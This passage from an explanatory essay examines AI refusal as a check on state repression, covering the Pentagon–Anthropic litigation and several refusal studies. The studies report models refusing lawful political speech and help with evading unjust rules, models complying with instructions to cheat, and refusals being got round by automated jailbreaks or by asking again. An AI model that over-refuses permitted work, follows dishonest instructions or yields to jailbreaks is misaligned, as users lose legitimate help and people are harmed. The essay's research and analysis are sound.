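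The D.C. Circuit's majority reached the opposite result under the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulating how it works. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he read section 4713 as applying regardless of intentions.

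Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" follows words about sabotage and malice, it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor with unwelcome terms must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

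The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, but their accounts of the Pentagon's motive are harder to reconcile. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he pointed out that the Pentagon had never retaliated during the company's years of public advocacy. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would end the contract, but not why it tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which fits Lin's account better.

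The judges also disagreed about how far Anthropic could enforce its limits. Lin described the two limits as purely contractual, since Anthropic could not prevent a breach or, like Microsoft in Israel, even see one. Katsas stressed that Anthropic could build its limits into a model through training, so that a defence system might fail when the Pentagon needed it. He cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users. In the best-documented case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model that refuses by itself would be a much stronger check than a contract that nobody can monitor, but under this ruling it also gives the government grounds to exclude the supplier.

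On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

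The exclusion applies in the meantime. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to put contractors who use Claude at risk.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had obtained the guarantees that Anthropic could not. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI would rely more on its own usage constraints than on protections in the contract. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". After public criticism, OpenAI said in March that it had added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the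 government buys.

In July OpenAI published principles that describe firmer limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the principles state that OpenAI's Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, these limits are at least as strict as those Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon may have given a friendlier supplier what it refused Anthropic, or the contracts may define the banned uses so narrowly that they forbid little beyond what is already illegal. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the full contracts.

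Less is known about the other companies' agreements. News reports in February said xAI had agreed to let its Grok model be used for any lawful purpose on classified systems. Reports in April described a similar agreement with Google. It reportedly says that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. Such limits state what the parties intend but leave the government to interpret them.

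### What the refusal cost the Pentagon

Competition between suppliers protects a government against hidden loyalties, but it also weakens any one supplier's refusal. Each extra clerk a project needs is one more person who might stop it, but when several companies sell much the same product, the government needs only one of them to agree. In a hypothetical case where four companies each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. If the threat of exclusion lowered each company's chance to 20%, all four would refuse about 0.16% of the time.

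The effect on the Pentagon's work largely fits this. On 5 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was nearly complete. The Pentagon therefore needed roughly seven months to replace a model that its secretary had called exquisite. Meanwhile, it kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran. The refusal did not interrupt that campaign, and Anthropic had not meant it to, since its limits did not cover targeting under human control.

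By 20 November, Michael had said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic forbade weapons development and battlefield management. This is hard to reconcile with the court rulings, which attribute the dispute to two narrower limits. RedState also reports that Anthropic did allow weapons development.

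The government still wanted the company's most advanced technology. Lin noted that, weeks after the designation, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The model's ability to find security flaws gave Anthropic some bargaining power, though perhaps only until its rivals released their next models.

The refusal therefore seems mostly to have moved the work to rivals after a transition of a few months. Nobody has published an estimate of what the transition cost, and there is no evidence that the refusal prevented any particular surveillance programme or weapon. The refusal may have had more effect on the rivals' terms. OpenAI lost a senior executive, received a protest letter from employees and saw uninstalls of its app rise by nearly 300%. This backlash gave it a reason to obtain and publish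 limits that the Pentagon had been trying to remove from AI contracts, though it might have asked for some of them anyway.

Refusing was more costly for Anthropic, which told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Katsas wrote sceptically about the harm, noting that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. A company that depended on military customers might not survive the same treatment. The National Law Review warns that the D.C. Circuit's reading could even cover a software supplier that cuts off customers who do not pay. If the ruling stands, a supplier with doubts will have good reason to keep quiet about them or avoid selling to the military.

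### Limits set by Congress

Civil liberties groups supported Anthropic's right to refuse. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation and its allies argued that the First Amendment protects the safeguards in Claude. But the foundation thinks Congress should set the limits on government surveillance. A law would still bind the Pentagon if it changed suppliers, and would answer the objection that unelected executives are making the rules.

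The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act is the bill that deals most directly with bought data. It would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data from brokers when they would need a court order to demand it from a phone or internet company. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would place limits much like Anthropic's on the Pentagon by law. Another Senate bill, on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, would help Congress learn what had gone wrong but would not ban any use. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, but it has not publicly settled which uses those are.

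These bills would leave gaps. A ban on buying data would not stop an agency from using AI to search records the government already holds, such as the tax and health files that ICE obtained. A ban that covered only the Pentagon would not bind ICE. Congress would also need a way to check classified systems, because neither a broker's customers nor the people in its data are likely to know when an agency has broken the rules.

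## Tests of whether AI models refuse to help with repression

A developer can limit a model's use by contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and can also train the model to refuse certain tasks. Such a model would partly restore the check that is lost when AI replaces clerks and soldiers who could refuse orders. Since 2025, several research groups have tested how often models refuse and whose requests they refuse.

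### A model as one of the "many hands"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Like Gene Sharp, it argues that rulers need the help of many people. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

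Under the document, Claude should mainly consider three things when judging whether power is legitimate: whether someone is gaining or using it by a process widely seen as fair, whether others can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Claude may decline to help and explain why, but for now Anthropic does not want it to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. A ministry that replaced its clerks with Claude might therefore still meet refusals, but it would be safer from leaks.

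The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different standard in *Law-Following AI* (2025), under which developers would build AI agents that refuse to break important laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, whoever gives the order. They worry about AI "henchmen" that would break the law for their masters, above all in government. An advantage of their standard is that legislatures write the rules and courts interpret them. The standard might have stopped Robodebt, although the model would have had to reject an in-house legal opinion that income averaging was lawful. It would do little against a government that had made its persecution legal. Anthropic's standard could cover that case, but only by letting the model judge the government.

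In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall sets out the case against relying on models to refuse to help with repression. The same request can describe ordinary public administration or the groundwork for repression, depending on facts the model cannot see. A model that refused everything open to abuse would be useless to most public offices, and it would let private companies decide what an elected government may ask for. This objection is strong for borderline requests but weak for flagrant ones. A human clerk also has to judge without all the facts, but he has more context from reading the newspapers and knowing what has happened to his neighbours.

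Anthropic can also change the rules, and says the constitution is likely to change in important ways. It asks Claude to put human oversight of AI above its other values when they conflict, so Claude may refuse an order from the company but should not resist if the company stops or retrains it. This is reasonable, since a model with mistaken values would be dangerous if nobody could correct it. But it means the refusals last only as long as the company wants them to. As Hall points out, the head of an AI company could alter a model at will, and no test of the public version would reveal it.

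If one model refuses, a state can also switch to another, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. The most compliant model available therefore matters more than the average one.

A model has one advantage over a human participant in that nobody can threaten to send it to a camp, as the authorities in Xinjiang threatened to do to police officers who wanted to resign. But copies of a model share the same training, so ten thousand copies are closer to one participant than to ten thousand. If the model refuses, a ministry using them loses that whole workforce at once, but if it agrees, few people may be left to object.

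### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

The best comparison of human and machine refusal concerns petty cheating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used a game in which people report the results of ten die rolls. Each report earns between one cent for a one and six cents for a six, so people can earn more by lying. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to do the reporting. The instructions went to another 975 people, who had a financial incentive to follow them, and to four language models.

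When told to cheat as much as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98% of the time. A second comparison used a tax game, in which participants could hide their earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied with roughly 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two games, people complied with only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully.

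Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting in that particular game and came at the end of the instructions. A general reminder about honesty had much less effect. A developer could add such bans automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of wrongdoing.

Delegation also affected the honesty of the people giving the orders. In two further experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 95% of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. Among those who had simple software report for them, honesty depended on how they instructed the software.

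| How people instructed the software | Share who asked for honest reports |
|---|---|
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| They chose example data from which it would learn | About 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The dial let people cheat without telling the machine to lie. Something similar may happen when a minister demands more savings and leaves the method to software. It reportedly happened when Israeli officers lowered Lavender's cut-off to get more targets. But when people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they treated machines and humans almost the same. In the tax game, they wanted machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents 85%, and in the die game there was no clear difference.

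These results are better evidence about machines than about how often people would refuse to take part in repression. The human agents gave up a little money if they refused. They had no commander, no comrades and no ideology that made the victims seem dangerous. The policemen at Józefów had all three, and most of them took part. The gap between people and machines could be much smaller for orders that people believe in. The four models are also long out of date, and developers have worked harder to prevent other kinds of misuse than to prevent cheating at dice.

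### How often models refuse authoritarian requests

Hall tested requests much closer to repression. In March 2026 he gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios included mass surveillance, disinformation and the targeting of critics, and some concerned abuses by AI companies instead of states. Models other than the one being tested scored each answer from one to five, and a score of four or more counted as resistance.

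Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. An official refused by Claude or GPT-5.4 could therefore have turned to DeepSeek.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models on 96 authoritarian requests adapted from Hall's. The requests covered eight subjects, including election manipulation, ethnic persecution and military coups. For eight of the models, the study compared 58 of these requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity, such as help with hacking or harassment.

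| Model | Developer's country | Refused authoritarian requests | Refused other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | United States | 21% | 84% |
| Doubao | China | 97% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | China | 88% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | China | 79% | 100% |

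Every model refused the authoritarian requests less often than the other requests. Developers may have trained their models more to refuse help with crimes that individuals commit, such as hacking, than with abuses by a state. But the researchers matched the two sets of requests for severity overall, not request by request, so some of the gap may come from the particular requests they chose.

The Chinese models refused 89% of authoritarian requests on average, compared with 65% for the American models. GPT-4o and Gemini account for the whole difference, since the other two American models also averaged 89%. The gap therefore does not show that Chinese developers are more careful about repression.

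DeepSeek complied with nearly 80% of Hall's direct requests but refused 79% of those in the later study. The two studies used different wording and scoring, and may have tested different versions of the model. A refusal rate therefore describes one version of a model and one set of questions, and a government that relied on a single published figure could badly misjudge how well the safeguard works. Neither study tested people on the same requests, so they don't show whether a model would refuse more often than the official it replaced.

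*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, October 2026) tested only surveillance requests and found refusal less common. Between March and May, the free public version of ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of 55 plainly worded requests. Hussain chose the requests to show what kinds of help the chatbot might give, so the 60% rate applies only to that set. One person scored the answers, and the public site did not disclose which version of the model answered. Surveillance also has lawful uses, and much of the information was probably available elsewhere, so not every answer made abuse easier.

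Across these studies, models refused less reliably when a task's harmful purpose was not apparent. This is a serious weakness because much of the clerical work in a state project looks ordinary. A high refusal rate also did not mean that a model's refusals were hard to get round. In separate, preliminary tests by Liu and colleagues, a standard automated method got round between 8% and 88% of refusals in English, depending on the model.

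### Refusing the government's critics

A model can also help a repressive government by refusing to help its critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies for such refusals in March. The Board, a group of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places, and repeated each request five times.

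The models refused 34% of the requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. They refused 14% of those about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. All the requests came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the first five countries' laws apply.

Some refusals cited danger to the people involved. That concern is reasonable for a protester in Bangkok but much weaker for one in Brisbane, although an exile may have relatives in their home country. Other answers cited foreign laws, or a general policy against criticising world leaders that the same model did not apply to Donald Trump or King Charles. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and the Board could not tell whether the pattern came from training data, deliberate rules or something else. The Board used cloud services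 with the providers' extra safety filters switched off, so people who use chat apps may see different refusal rates.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger difference when they asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the place and the government in each request. The four Chinese models in the table refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of those about other countries. Kimi, for example, would help organise a petition in Canada but not the same petition in China. The four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about other countries.

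The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests for help with organising people, compared with 33% of requests for help with expressing an opinion. The gap held even when the activity supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about criticism. The models were therefore least willing to help with organising, which is what resistance needs most, according to Sharp.

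Citizens who resist also often have to break rules, as the forgers in the occupied Netherlands did. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models consider how good a rule is before refusing to help someone get round it. They used an AI model to write 1,290 cases. In most, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, the body that imposed it had no proper authority, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The rest involved fair rules, for comparison.

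The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families. On average, the models gave practical help in 25% of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience, compared with 4% of those where it did. When the authority was illegitimate, the situation closest to persecution, they helped more often, but still only 33% of the time. Some refusals were sensible, because more than half of the cases called for information that could itself be dangerous. In the other cases, the models still failed to help about 60% of the time.

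Many of the cases involved landlords, employers or schools, where a refusal harms the user far less than it would under persecution. But the study suggests that models can recognise a bad rule and still refuse. They discussed what was wrong with the rule in 58% of the relevant cases, although human reviewers found that the AI judge credited them with this too readily. Liu and colleagues similarly found that three Chinese models could nearly always tell political criticism from an attempt to organise people, yet refused to help with some of the criticism anyway. Better training might therefore improve models' behaviour without making them more intelligent.

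A comparison with Hall's results suggests that many refusals that look principled come from general caution. GPT-5.4 resisted all his direct requests, but versions of it helped users evade rules that did not deserve obedience in only 8% to 11% of cases. Grok 4 helped in 58% of those cases, but also with 34% of attempts to evade fair rules and with half of Hall's direct requests. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude's and Gemini's responses depended most on whether a rule was legitimate, but no model reliably helped users break bad rules while refusing to help break good ones. Anthropic's "many hands" proposal needs a model that can make that distinction. A model that refused everyone might obstruct a ministry's records office, but it would also have refused to help Alice Cohn, who forged identity cards for the Dutch resistance.

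### Government versions and open models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that the public or ordinary businesses can use. A government may get a version with different training or fewer filters. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Suppliers in the United States have a reason to provide governments with a version that refuses less, because an appeals court there has accepted that a model can be excluded from defence work on the grounds that it was trained to refuse.

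The same model may behave differently inside a ministry. Hall, Liu and colleagues, and Pattison and colleagues all tested models without standing instructions from an employer. A ministry would normally add instructions that describe the office, its legal powers and the work it expects. These might make a model more willing to help, or they might reveal a purpose that the model would refuse to serve. To find out, someone would have to test the version the ministry uses, with its real instructions and data. Outsiders could test classified systems only with the government's permission.

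Open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, so a government can run a copy on its own computers, where the developer cannot see how it is used or withdraw it. The government can also retrain the copy to refuse less. A refusal rate for an open-weight model describes the version its developer released, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave after a government had changed it. A ministry also does not need the most capable model to match two lists of names, so it may lose little if the leading models refuse.

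A model's refusal also lacks some of the effects of a person's. A clerk who refuses may encourage his colleagues to object, but when a model refuses, usually only the user knows. The user can also ask again, and in the Oversight Board's tests some models refused a request once and fulfilled it another time. If a model refuses a request nine times out of ten and each answer is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting help at least once.

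Getting a model to comply once may be enough if the request is for software, because the finished program keeps running without further help from the model. The occupiers of the Netherlands, by contrast, needed clerks to keep working for months. The program also has no way to refuse an order, and neither did Robodebt or simple rules of the kind that flagged people in Xinjiang. A language model might have declined to write the Robodebt software, but programmers wrote it without one.
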